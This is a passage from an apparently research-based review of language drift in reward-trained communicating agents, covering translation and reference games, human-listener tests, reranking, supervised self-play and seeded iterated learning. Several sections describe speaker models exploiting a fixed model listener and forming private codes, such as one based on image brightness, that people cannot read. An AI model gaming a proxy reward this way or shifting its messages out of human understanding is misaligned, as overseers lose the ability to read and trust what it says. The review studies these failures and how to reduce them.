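| WikiText103 | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
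| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Training for fluency adds between 9 and 13 points to the English BLEU score, compared with between 1 and 2 for grounding. Grounding alone leaves the score at 14.20, far below its starting point of 27.18. BLEU favors fluency here because a message can match a photograph without being grammatical. The best combination reaches 26.24, slightly below the original score.

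The choice of text for the language model mattered about as much as the photographs did. MS COCO captions without grounding gave a higher English BLEU score (25.05) than Wikipedia with grounding (23.65) or all three collections with grounding (24.75). The speaker had learned its English from talks, and a language model trained on captions steers it toward the way people write captions. This can raise BLEU even where the speaker's English wasn't drifting, so part of the gain may not come from preventing drift.

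Lee and colleagues tested whether the gain from grounding was real by comparing the English sentences of paired models, and the difference was significant at *p* < 0.02 with every language model. They used only the median run out of three, so the test doesn't account for variation between runs, which was sometimes large. With the Wikipedia language model, grounding added 2.0 points, while the standard deviation across runs was 1.25 without grounding and 1.91 with it. Still, chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because grounding improved both the English and the German in all five rows.

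The word counts show more clearly what each reward contributed. The next table shows how often each speaker produced a word of a given type when the human reference contained it, using test sentences from the TED talks.

| Type of word | No added reward | Fluency | Fluency and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stops | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
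| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The fluency reward restored the grammatical words but barely improved nouns and verbs. Adjectives fell from 32% to 21%, which is consistent with the example in which the jacket lost its color. Adding grounding restored the adjectives, improved the verbs, and removed the stray quotation marks from the list of most frequent tokens. Since the talks have no photographs, this is also some evidence that grounding helps with sentences outside the captions it was trained on. The vocabulary remained smaller than before fine-tuning, at 2,550 tokens on Multi30k.

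### How far the result reaches

Lee and colleagues write that their findings apply generally to policy gradient fine-tuning of models that generate language. The experiment supports this only in part, because its speaker was a single-layer network that made many mistakes in English before the game began. A larger model might retain its English better because its English is better to begin with, or it might find private codes faster, and a translation game at this size can't show which. The drift doesn't depend on REINFORCE, though, since Lu and colleagues later found it in the same game with Gumbel-softmax training.

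In their rerun, the English score fell from 29.39 to 14.5 without the length cap but only to 23.41 with it, while the German score was nearly the same in both cases. Much of the drift in the uncapped game was therefore padding that did little for the translation, and the cap conceals it. The drop of about 6 points with the cap was also much smaller than the 14.8 points that Lee and colleagues measured, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how the speaker is trained.

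Photo captions are easy to ground because they describe visible things, and Multi30k supplies a photograph for every sentence. A negotiator who writes "I'll take the hats if you throw in a book next time" is making a conditional offer, and no photograph would show whether the words still meant that. *p_G* would need something in place of the photograph, such as a record of what the speaker intended or later did.

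The grounding model measures meaning imperfectly, even for captions. Faghri and colleagues report that their model, using fixed image features as Lee and colleagues' did, ranked the right Flickr30k photograph first among 1,000 for 32.3% of captions and in the top ten for 72.1%. A model this accurate can distinguish a child on a rock from a football match, but it will miss many finer distinctions.

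*Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested such distinctions. The experiment added 60 false versions of each caption to the pool, changing a noun in 20, a number in 20 and a relation between objects in 20. VSE++ became significantly less accurate at finding the right caption, though the changed nouns reduced its accuracy least. *UniVSE* (2019) reports a similar weakness in existing retrieval models. A grounding reward based on such a model should therefore be better at keeping "child" from turning into "punk" than at keeping "two" from turning into "three", or "on" from turning into "under".

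Like any fixed listener, the grounding model can also give high scores to strings that no person would write. The fluency reward may help by penalizing such strings, which would be one reason to use the two rewards together. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The game also leaves out pragmatic drift. The listener has to reproduce a whole caption rather than choose between two photographs, so the pair can't settle on a true but vague sentence as the signal for one of them. No person acted on the messages, though a reader might still understand some of the drifted ones. Measuring how much understanding people lose when the English score falls by 15 points would require experiments in which people replace the model listener.

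## Testing drifted speakers on human listeners, 2020

In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers in several ways to play a reference game with a model listener. They then showed the speakers' messages to human listeners and counted how often the listeners picked the right picture.

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of about 10,000 clip-art scenes based on Zitnick and Parikh's *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction* (2013). They show two cartoon children, Mike and Jenny, with animals, food, hats and tents. Each scene has about six human captions, which tend to describe different things. For example, one scene's captions include "Jenny is scared of the bear" and "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire". Lazaridou and colleagues chose these scenes over photographs because people often caption a photograph in much the same way, which would leave a speaker little to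 choose from.

Each game uses two scenes, a target and one distractor. The researchers made an easy set of 1,000 pairs and a difficult set of 1,000 pairs in which the scenes are more alike.

They also measured how well people do with human captions. One person played the speaker but could only send an existing caption of the target. With a random caption, which was good English but ignored the distractor, the human listener was right in 81% of difficult games. When the speaker saw both scenes and chose a caption to distinguish the target from the distractor, this rose to 97%. Each figure comes from only 50 games, but the difference is large.

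### The two model listeners

The speakers played with both a co-trained listener and a fixed one. The fixed listener had already trained on human captions. For each target, its training used the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, after adjusting for length.

In the main comparison, each speaker was trained jointly with its own listener, and the researchers used the fixed listener only as an extra test. They then collected 400 human judgments per speaker on difficult pairs. Each session mixed messages from several speakers so that people couldn't get used to any one speaker's habits.

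### Speakers that people understood less after training

The table gives the share of difficult games that each listener got right. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from nothing | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
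| Multi-task, low weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, high weight on captions | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The speaker in the first row started with 100 meaningless symbols and learned only from reward. It had the best score with its own listener, but people given its messages did no better than chance.

The captioning speaker is the baseline for the other speakers. It learned from human captions to describe single scenes and never trained on the game. It sees only the target and writes its caption by taking the most probable word at each step.

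Reward fine-tuning starts from this captioner and trains it further with REINFORCE. Without a KL penalty, fine-tuning raised success with the co-trained listener by 5 points over plain captioning but lowered success with people by 16. With the penalty, which penalizes the speaker for moving away from the captioner's word probabilities, success with people was still 9 points below plain captioning, and the gain with the co-trained listener shrank to 2 points.

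With 400 judgments per speaker, the standard error of a difference between two speakers is about 3 points, so a 9-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. However, people judged the captioner and the fine-tuned speakers in different sessions, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

A stronger penalty might have kept more of the English. Lazaridou and colleagues report only one weight, 0.1, which they selected by performance in the game on validation pictures. Fine-tuning also had limited room to improve the speaker in this setup. The captioner took one picture as input and the researchers couldn't easily add another, so the fine-tuned speaker never saw the distractor. It could learn which details usually distinguish scenes, but it couldn't tell which detail distinguished the target from the distractor in a particular game.

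The multi-task speakers learned from captions and reward at the same time. They learned the game much better than the fine-tuned speakers, scoring 0.94 with the co-trained listener, but this did not help human listeners, who scored 0.71. Giving the captions ten times as much weight lowered the human score by 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

For a scene with a tent, the speaker without a KL penalty wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The speaker with the penalty wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but puts Mike in the wrong place. The multi-task speaker with the low caption weight wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent".

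### Choosing captions instead of changing the captioner

In all of these speakers the reward changes the same weights that produce the English. Lazaridou and colleagues' alternative, reranking, keeps the two apart:

1. Train a captioner on human captions, then freeze its weights.
2. For each game, sample 20 captions of the target from it.
3. Give each caption a score that depends on both pictures.
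4. Turn the scores into probabilities, pick a caption and send it.
5. Use REINFORCE to update only the weights that compute the score.

The reward can change which of the 20 captions the speaker sends, but it can't break the captioner's grammar because it isn't used to train the captioner.

The researchers tried two scoring formulas. The product of experts gives a caption *s* the probability

π(*s*) ∝ *q*(*s* | target, distractor) · *p*(*s* | target)^λ.

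Here *p* is the captioner's probability for the caption, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 20 samples add up to one, and *q* is the learned part. To compute *q*, the speaker represents each caption by its words, ignoring their order, and combines the two pictures into a single vector. It then takes the dot product of that vector with each caption's representation and applies a softmax across the 20 captions. With λ = 0, the speaker uses only *q*.

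The noisy-channel formula is

π(*s*) ∝ *r*(target | *s*, both pictures) · *p*(*s* | target).

The learned part *r* is now the speaker's estimate of how a listener will respond. The speaker compares the caption with each picture separately and applies the softmax across the two pictures. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny has a ball" 0.4. Mike has a hat in both pictures, so *r* is 0.5 for the first caption. Jenny has a ball only in the target, so *r* is higher for the second, say 0.9. Multiplying each caption's probability by its *r* gives 0.30 and 0.36, so the speaker sends the second caption 55% of the time, although the captioner favored the first.

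| Reranking speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

People did at least as well with either reranker as with plain captioning, but only the noisy channel's improvement, from 0.78 to 0.86, was statistically significant. The noisy channel was also the only reward-trained speaker in the two tables that people understood better than its co-trained listener did. The product of experts scored higher than the noisy channel with the co-trained listener, but it scored 11 points lower with people than with that listener.

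One of its messages suggests how it lost some of those points. For the scene with the tent it chose "the tent is in the tree", and Lazaridou and colleagues report that this speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground. Freezing the captioner does much more to keep messages grammatical than to keep them true, because some of the captioner's 20 samples are false and the reranker will learn to send those if they earn reward.

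The researchers' 2019 workshop paper, *Structural and functional learning for learning language use*, tested an earlier version of the method only with co-trained listeners. Reranking by reward alone looked like the best way to keep English, scoring 0.95 on the hard Abstract Scenes pairs against 0.88 when the captioner's probability had full weight. The paper lists the output of both as natural language, though it warns that such a speaker might call cats dogs. Those results favored dropping the captioner's probability from the formula. The 2020 test with people gave no clear reason to do so, since the two versions of the product of experts scored within 3 points of each other and the noisy channel, which keeps the probability, beat both.

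#### An earlier reranker without training

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, had already sampled captions of the same clip-art scenes and used a model listener to choose among them. They trained the listener on ordinary captions and did no further training to choose among the samples. People were right 81% of the time with the chosen captions and 64% with unselected ones. On pairs that differed in a single object, the figures were 68% and 53%.

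Andreas and Klein worried that choosing captions only by an imperfect listener's score could produce sentences unlike anything people say. They scored each caption by *p*^λ · *L*^(1−λ), where *p* is the captioner's probability for the caption and *L* is the listener's probability for the target. Captions were most accurate at λ = 0, but less fluent. Raising λ to just 0.02 increased fluency to 4.8 out of 5, the same as for plain captions, with no substantial loss of accuracy.

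They also varied the number of sampled captions to choose from. Accuracy was 66% with one, 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on samples limits their method. The reward does not affect which captions the captioner proposes. If one caption in ten would identify the target, 20 samples contain at least one such caption 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), but this falls to 18% if only one in a hundred would. A captioner trained on these scenes proposes relevant sentences, but the researchers expect poor results from a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the scene.

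### Which automatic measures predicted human success

Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the message's log-probability under a language model, and semantic drift by its log-probability under a model that is also given the target. They added two measures of overlap with the target's human captions. One counts shared words, excluding common ones such as "the", and the other counts shared three-word sequences. Lower values on all four measures mean more drift.

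| Speaker | Log-probability | Log-probability given the picture | Word overlap | Three-word overlap | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.6 | −7.7 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | −442.0 | −279.6 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task, low caption weight | −18.1 | −19.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
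| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.2 | −8.8 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Noisy channel | −10.0 | −8.6 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

The measures clearly separate the speaker that repeats "camping" from the others, but they are less useful for ranking the rest. The captioner's messages are the most probable in the table, yet people did better with both rerankers. The multi-task speaker shares more words with the human captions than the captioner does but far fewer three-word sequences, which fits its tendency to put the right words in the wrong order.

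For each speaker, the researchers also checked whether the measures differed between messages that people had interpreted correctly and messages they hadn't. They did this for nine speakers, the six above and three variants. Word overlap differed significantly for six of the nine, three-word overlap for five and plain log-probability for three. Log-probability given the picture, the measure designed for semantic drift, didn't differ significantly for any.

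The best predictors need human captions of the target, which developers often won't have. None of the four measures predicted which messages would fail for the noisy-channel speaker, which people understood best.

### True captions with a private meaning

Lower human scores could still come entirely from broken grammar and wrong words. To test whether pragmatic drift happens without either, Lazaridou and colleagues removed the captioner and limited the speaker to choosing among the captions, up to five, that people had written for the target. Every message was therefore human English that described the target. The speaker used the product-of-experts formula and trained jointly with a listener.

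The researchers then let the reward change more of the two agents. In the experiments above, they had frozen the image networks, which convert pictures into vectors, while the speaker and the co-trained listener trained on the game. Here they unfroze the speaker's image network, then the listener's as well.

| Weights trained by the game | Co-trained listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
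| Caption scores only | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Also both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

As more weights were trained, the model listener's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while human listeners' scores fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The messages stayed fluent and true, but the speaker chose different true captions and the listener interpreted them differently.

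In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so people had to guess, but the model listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and model listener had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target picture had darker pixels.

The speaker and model listener could succeed with a simple code based on brightness. Suppose "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling" are true of both scenes. The speaker can use the hat caption when the target is the darker scene and the smile caption when it is the brighter one. The model listener then chooses correctly every time, while a person would be right half the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, the speaker gets 1 per game with the model listener and would average 0 with a person.

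This may be why the image networks matter. They were originally trained to recognise objects, and may represent brightness only faintly when frozen. When both networks can change, the agents can make a feature like brightness as prominent as their code requires. The researchers did not examine which features the pair used.

Most of the 12-point swing comes from the model listener's 8-point gain, and sampling error could account for a good part of people's 4-point decline. But the gain is also evidence of a private code. If people succeed on every clear caption and guess on every ambiguous one with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 0.88 means that about 24% of the captions were ambiguous. A model listener that used only the English meaning of those captions would also score about 0.88, but this one scored 0.96. Careless mistakes by the human judges can't explain the trend, because they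 would affect all three rows.

The difference between model and human success measures pragmatic drift here because the English is held constant. For the speaker trained from scratch, the difference is 0.48, but that reflects a language with no English in it.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, compared how well agents did with people to how well two people did together. The difference shows developers how much room is left for improvement, but a speaker that merely writes clumsy captions will also do worse than a human pair. Gupta and colleagues trained each agent with a growing collection of past partners, so that a code shared with only one partner earned less reward. In 1,000 games with human listeners, their speaker came closer to the human pairs' performance than any other method they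 tested. People never played consecutive games with the same agent, which kept them from learning its conventions.

Pragmatic drift cannot be confirmed without testing speakers on human listeners. *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) reports that speakers trained to reason about their listeners in a color-naming game matched people's wording less well than the simpler speaker they started from. It suggests pragmatic drift as the cause for one of these speakers, but notes that nobody knows how people would have interpreted the different wording.

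### The fixed listener as a stand-in for people

A fixed listener can't adopt a new convention, and in the main comparison it was a good substitute for human listeners. Across the nine speakers with drift measurements, its score differed from the human score by about 2 points on average, compared with about 11 points for the co-trained listeners. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the fixed listener's success significantly predicted human success.

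None of those speakers had trained with the fixed listener, however. The researchers then retrained four speakers using that listener as the source of reward.

| Speaker | People, after co-training | Fixed listener, after training with it | People, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task, low caption weight | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
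| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

People understood three of the four speakers better than before, and the multi-task speaker slightly worse. The speaker fine-tuned with a KL penalty improved most, by 6 points to 0.75, but remained below the untouched captioner's 0.78.

The fixed listener's scores also became a less reliable guide to people's scores once speakers had trained to raise them. This was clearest for the product of experts, where the fixed listener and people both scored 0.81 before retraining. Retraining raised the listener's score by 12 points and people's by 5, so more than half of the listener's gain did not carry over to people. For the multi-task speaker, the gap between the two scores grew from zero to 12 points. Only the noisy channel kept them within a point of each other.

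Success with the training listener can be misleading, so developers who train with one fixed listener need to measure the result with a different one, or with people. Wang and colleagues trained speakers in a reference game with three pictures of colored shapes, then tested each speaker with its own fixed listener and with another listener that had learned the same task from separate data. When speakers could use only the 15 tokens of the shape captions, success was 99% with the training listener and 80% with the other one. When they could use the whole GPT-2 vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, success was 98% with the training listener but 37% with the other one, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In that case, only 1% of the tokens they sent came from the vocabulary of the shape captions.

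These speakers learned from the listener's response alone, with no captions to imitate, a much harsher setting than reranking. The comparison still suggests that the rerankers transferred so well to people because they could send only sentences that a captioner had proposed, which gave them few chances to find strings that happened to work on one listener.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the probabilities of several fixed listeners. Each had trained on different data from a different random start, so they agreed on real captions but tended to disagree about nonsense. A string that happened to make one listener certain therefore got little reward unless it also worked on the others. With 30 listeners, speakers did as well with unfamiliar listeners as in training, and the share of shape-caption tokens rose from 1% to 48%. Simulating a group with dropout, which randomly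 switches off parts of a single listener, didn't help. The tests used only model listeners, so they don't show how much of the improvement people would notice.

By 2026 the starting models were far better, and fine-tuning against a fixed listener could help human listeners too. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, used REINFORCE to fine-tune Molmo-7B-D, a pretrained vision-language model, to describe an object in a photograph. People found the right object 75.2% of the time from the original model's descriptions, and as much as 86% of the time after it was trained with ordinary model listeners. In the 2020 experiment, fine-tuning had lowered people's accuracy, but the two experiments used different models, pictures and listeners, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

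The improvement came with longer descriptions, which grew from an average of 15.4 words to as many as 24.4 after training with ordinary listeners. A reward based only on the right choice doesn't penalize extra words. Wright and Suhr therefore also trained a listener on recordings of people's eye movements to estimate where a person would look after each word. One of their rewards credits only the words up to the point where the estimated gaze first reaches the target, plus the decision to stop. Speakers trained with the gaze listener used as few as 4.0 words, and people succeeded up to 80.0% of the time. The human data used to train the listener thus influenced both the length of the messages and how accurately people understood them.

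Developers of dialogue agents now face the same choice when they pick a language model to stand in for the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong, much as the simulated partner in the negotiation game rarely walked away from a deal. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Both studies use simulated users only to test agents. Training agents against them would add the optimization pressure that caused the gap between results with the fixed listener and results with people in 2020.

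## Mixing in human data and retraining by imitation, 2016–2021

Reranking protects the speaker's English because the reward does not change the weights that produce it. Several groups instead let the reward change those weights, and corrected the speaker by continuing to train it on examples of the right language. The examples came from people or from a model that had not yet drifted far.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used an early form of this correction on agents that had no prior training in English. The agents played a reference game with two photographs, in which the speaker could send only one of 100 symbols. When trained on reward alone, pairs succeeded in practically every game, but their symbols only loosely followed categories such as mammals or weapons. The researchers then switched the speaker at random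 between playing the game and labeling photographs with 100 English nouns, with half the time spent on each. Both tasks used the same layers for processing images, so training on labeling could affect which symbol the speaker sent in the game.

The speaker and listener still reached full success. On 632 test pairs whose target had one of the 100 labels, the speaker sent exactly that label 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In the other games, the listener could find the target without the correct label, so the speaker earned no extra reward for using it.

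A second speaker learned the same labels but played with photographs that mostly showed other things. People who saw its word and both photographs chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model listener had picked the right photograph in all of these games. Some words worked by association. For example, all ten people who saw "dolphin" chose the photograph of a stretch of sea.

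### Returning to human examples between games

Lewis and colleagues had interleaved reward and imitation in a similar way for their negotiation agents. In 2019 Gupta, Lowe and colleagues, in *Seeded self-play for language learning*, described the mixture as a general recipe. Developers train a speaker and a listener on a small set of human examples, let them play the game together, and return to the examples often enough to keep both agents accurate on them. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, called the whole family of such methods supervised self-play. One version puts everything into a single loss, which *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* writes in the form

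*L* = *L*_game + α *L*_human.

*L*_game falls as the pair succeeds more often, and *L*_human is the cross-entropy on human text. The weight α sets the penalty for departing from human text relative to the penalty for failing in the game. Developers who alternate between updates on the two losses set the same balance by choosing how many of each to run.

Lowe and colleagues compared several schedules:

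- training on all the human examples first and then only on the game
- training on the game first and then on the human examples
- choosing at random at every step, as the speaker that labeled photographs did
- training on the human examples first and then alternating blocks of game updates with blocks of supervised updates
- alternating in the same way while freezing the speaker, either throughout or at random moments.

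The experiments used two games: an object-description game with an artificial language of 60 words, and a reference game with ten photographs and English captions. In both, the measure was how well the trained listener understood an expert speaker of the target language. The results therefore show how well agents learn to understand a human-like language, and are only indirect evidence of how far a speaker drifts.

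Human examples worked best when the agents learned from all of them before playing. The order matters because the examples rarely cover everything. Suppose the only human example is that "dog" means the dog. A pair of agents that learns this first has two words left for the cat and the horse. The reward favors using a different word for each, but it doesn't indicate which word is English for the cat.

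Suppose the pair plays first and settles on "cat" for the dog, "horse" for the cat and "dog" for the horse. When the listener then learns that "dog" means the dog, it still takes "cat" to mean the dog and has no word for the horse. Lowe and colleagues found both patterns in a game with ten objects and ten words.

They also gave the game-first order an unrealistic advantage by building a population of artificial languages with exactly the structure of the target language, differing only in word order and in what each word stood for. To reach 95% accuracy, an agent that learned from this population still needed three times as many examples of the target language as an agent whose population had started from such examples.

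In the photograph game, agents that trained on human examples only at the start did much worse than agents on the other schedules. Accuracy with the expert speaker usually fell after each block of game updates, then rose above its earlier level after the next block of supervised training. Freezing the speaker helped slightly. The remaining differences were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the ranking would hold in another domain.

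Training agents through the game is useful mainly because human examples are scarce. Gupta, Lowe and colleagues trained listeners to learn a new artificial language quickly by first practising with other populations of agents. To reach 95% accuracy, a listener needed about 150 examples without practice, 60 after practising on hand-built languages, and 20 after practising with populations produced by seeded self-play. *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) studies agents that can practise only one role with an outside partner, and uses self-play to train them for the other role.

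None of this guarantees that people will understand the speaker better, and with the multi-task speakers of 2020 they understood it less well.

### Training a copy and imitating it

Supervised self-play depends on human text that suits the task. The seeded iterated learning of Lu and colleagues uses no human text after pretraining. Its examples come from a temporary copy of the agent itself:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, called the students. The copies are the teachers.
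2. Train the two teachers together on the game for *k*₁ steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write its most probable message for each of many scenarios.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for *k*₂ steps.
5. Hold the student speaker fixed and train the student listener on the game for *k*₂′ steps, so that it adjusts to the new messages.
6. Discard the teachers and repeat from the first step.

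The student speaker never trains on the reward directly. It can learn what the teacher has discovered only from examples, and it has limited time to do so.

The idea comes from Simon Kirby's work on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Suppose a language has names for 25 objects, one for each combination of five colors and five shapes, and a child hears only ten of the names. If each name consists of a color word and a shape word, ten examples can be enough to work out all 25. If the names are unrelated, the child has to invent the other 15. Regular patterns therefore survive from one generation to the next, while exceptions tend to disappear.

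Kirby's learners start from nothing and see few examples. Lu and colleagues limit the number of training steps instead, because neural networks generalise less reliably than the learners in his model. A pattern found in most of the teacher's messages influences almost every update, while a private word for one rare object influences only a few. The student also starts with its earlier language and keeps whatever imitation has not had time to replace.

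Training the student on only the teacher's most probable message also removes some drift. If a teacher has come to write "punk" for a child 40% of the time and "child" the other 60%, its examples may contain only "child". But this filter preserves any regular usage, even if it is wrong in English. If a teacher consistently swapped two common words, its examples would contain the swap, and the student could learn it over several rounds.

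Lu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which ordinary iterated learning converges to a language that reflects the learners' biases, whatever language came first. The starting point of each new student therefore matters. Starting every student from the original pretrained model would pull it back toward English, but when they tried this, the task score soon stopped improving, so each student continues from the previous one.

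### A game with 3,125 objects

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on objects with five properties, each with five possible values, which gives 3,125 possible objects. The starting language has one word for each of the 25 values. The speaker describes an object in five words, and the listener has to reconstruct the object from them. The language score is the share of words that match the starting language, and the task score is the share of properties that the listener gets right.

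Pretraining used only 10 objects because agents that saw more solved the game perfectly in the starting language, leaving no drift to study. Both scores began at about 65%. The agents then played with 30 other objects, and the researchers tested them on the remaining objects.

Unconstrained training and supervised self-play raised both scores, but the task score ended higher than the language score, so the agents had communicated some objects successfully with the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored significantly higher than either on both measures. All three methods reached 100% success on the objects used in the game, so its advantage was that the language extended better to new objects.

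The researchers also varied the lengths of the two phases. For any amount of imitation, a moderate amount of game training worked best. With too little, each imitation phase began before the teacher had learned anything useful, and with too much, the teacher had already drifted. Too little imitation also gave poor results, because the student didn't absorb what the teacher had learned.

Lu and colleagues expected that limiting the number of imitation steps would filter out drift, but very long imitation did no harm when the student imitated only the teacher's single most probable message. When the student instead imitated the teacher's full probabilities for every word, longer imitation lowered the language score. They take this as confirmation that limited imitation filters out drift, but it also suggests that choosing only the most probable message had filtered out some of the drift in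 the first experiment.

### Seeded iterated learning in the translation game

Lu and colleagues then used the French–English–German translation game, with 4,000 steps of game training followed by 200 steps of imitation and 300 for the listener. They measured the two BLEU scores as well as the negative log-likelihood of the English under a caption model, which is lower for more ordinary English. They also measured how often an image-retrieval model could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20.

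| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Fixed speaker, trained listener | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Unconstrained training | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
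| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Lu and colleagues report in the text that unconstrained training raised German BLEU by 11.32 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2, but the scores in their table imply an English loss of 14.9 points. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged.

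In supervised self-play, raising α improves the English score and lowers the German score. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds more than 10 points in English and lowers German by almost nothing, while going from 1 to 5 adds about one point in English and lowers German by 2.7. At α = 1, supervised self-play scores within a point of seeded iterated learning in German and slightly higher in English.

Seeded iterated learning made the English more ordinary but no more informative about the photograph. Its retrieval accuracy stayed at the pretrained level, while supervised self-play at α = 1 raised accuracy by almost two points. This is consistent with how seeded iterated learning works, since it imitates its own output without checking that output against the photograph during the imitation step. Both methods still failed on unusual captions. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, seeded iterated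 learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad".

Participants in a 22-person test clearly preferred either method to unconstrained training. Those who could also see the French sentence chose seeded iterated learning over the other method 63% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

After most rounds of imitation, the student's English was more ordinary than its teacher's, so imitation did remove some of the drift. But the cycle held drift back only while it ran. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with normal game training, the English score dropped sharply while the German kept improving, so the cycle had not made the speaker more resistant to drift.

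### Late collapse and a combined method

The good result for supervised self-play at α = 1 also depends on when training stops. The follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, reports that the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly and reproducibly collapsed. A larger α delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and also lowered the German score.

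Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but the speaker it trained became a worse model of what people write, even though its own messages looked like ordinary English. When given the French captions, this speaker assigned much lower probability to the human English translations than a speaker trained by supervised self-play did.

In the combined method, SSIL, the teacher also trains on human text, minimising *L*_game + α *L*_human, and the student then imitates the teacher's messages as before. In the translation game, SSIL avoided the late collapse, gave the highest English BLEU and had a German score similar to those of the two original methods. The speaker's estimates for human translations were better than with seeded iterated learning but worse than with supervised self-play.

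The researchers also tried mixing human sentences from the pretraining data with the teacher's messages in the student's examples. The results depended heavily on the proportions, and even the best mixture did worse than SSIL.

The researchers explain the collapse by comparing the gradients of the two losses, which are the directions in which each loss would change the speaker's weights. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. When it is negative, a small step along one gradient to lower its loss raises the other loss. Early in supervised self-play, the cosine between the game gradient and the human-text gradient stayed near zero. It began to turn negative when the English score collapsed. SSIL showed no such trend. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the human text, which came from talks, and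 the game's photo captions.

They say the exact mechanism is unclear, and the timing doesn't establish it. Once a speaker has drifted, imitating people and succeeding with its listener require different changes, so opposed gradients could result from the drift as well as cause it.

### More partners

To discourage private shorthand in the visual dialogue game, Agarwal and colleagues trained one questioner with three answerers, or three questioners with one answerer. For each batch of photographs they picked a partner at random, and both agents learned from the conversation.

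Sixty-one people read dialogues about 102 photographs and ranked four systems from 1 (best) to 4. The table shows each system's average rank.

| Quality | Imitation only | One questioner, one answerer | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
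| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

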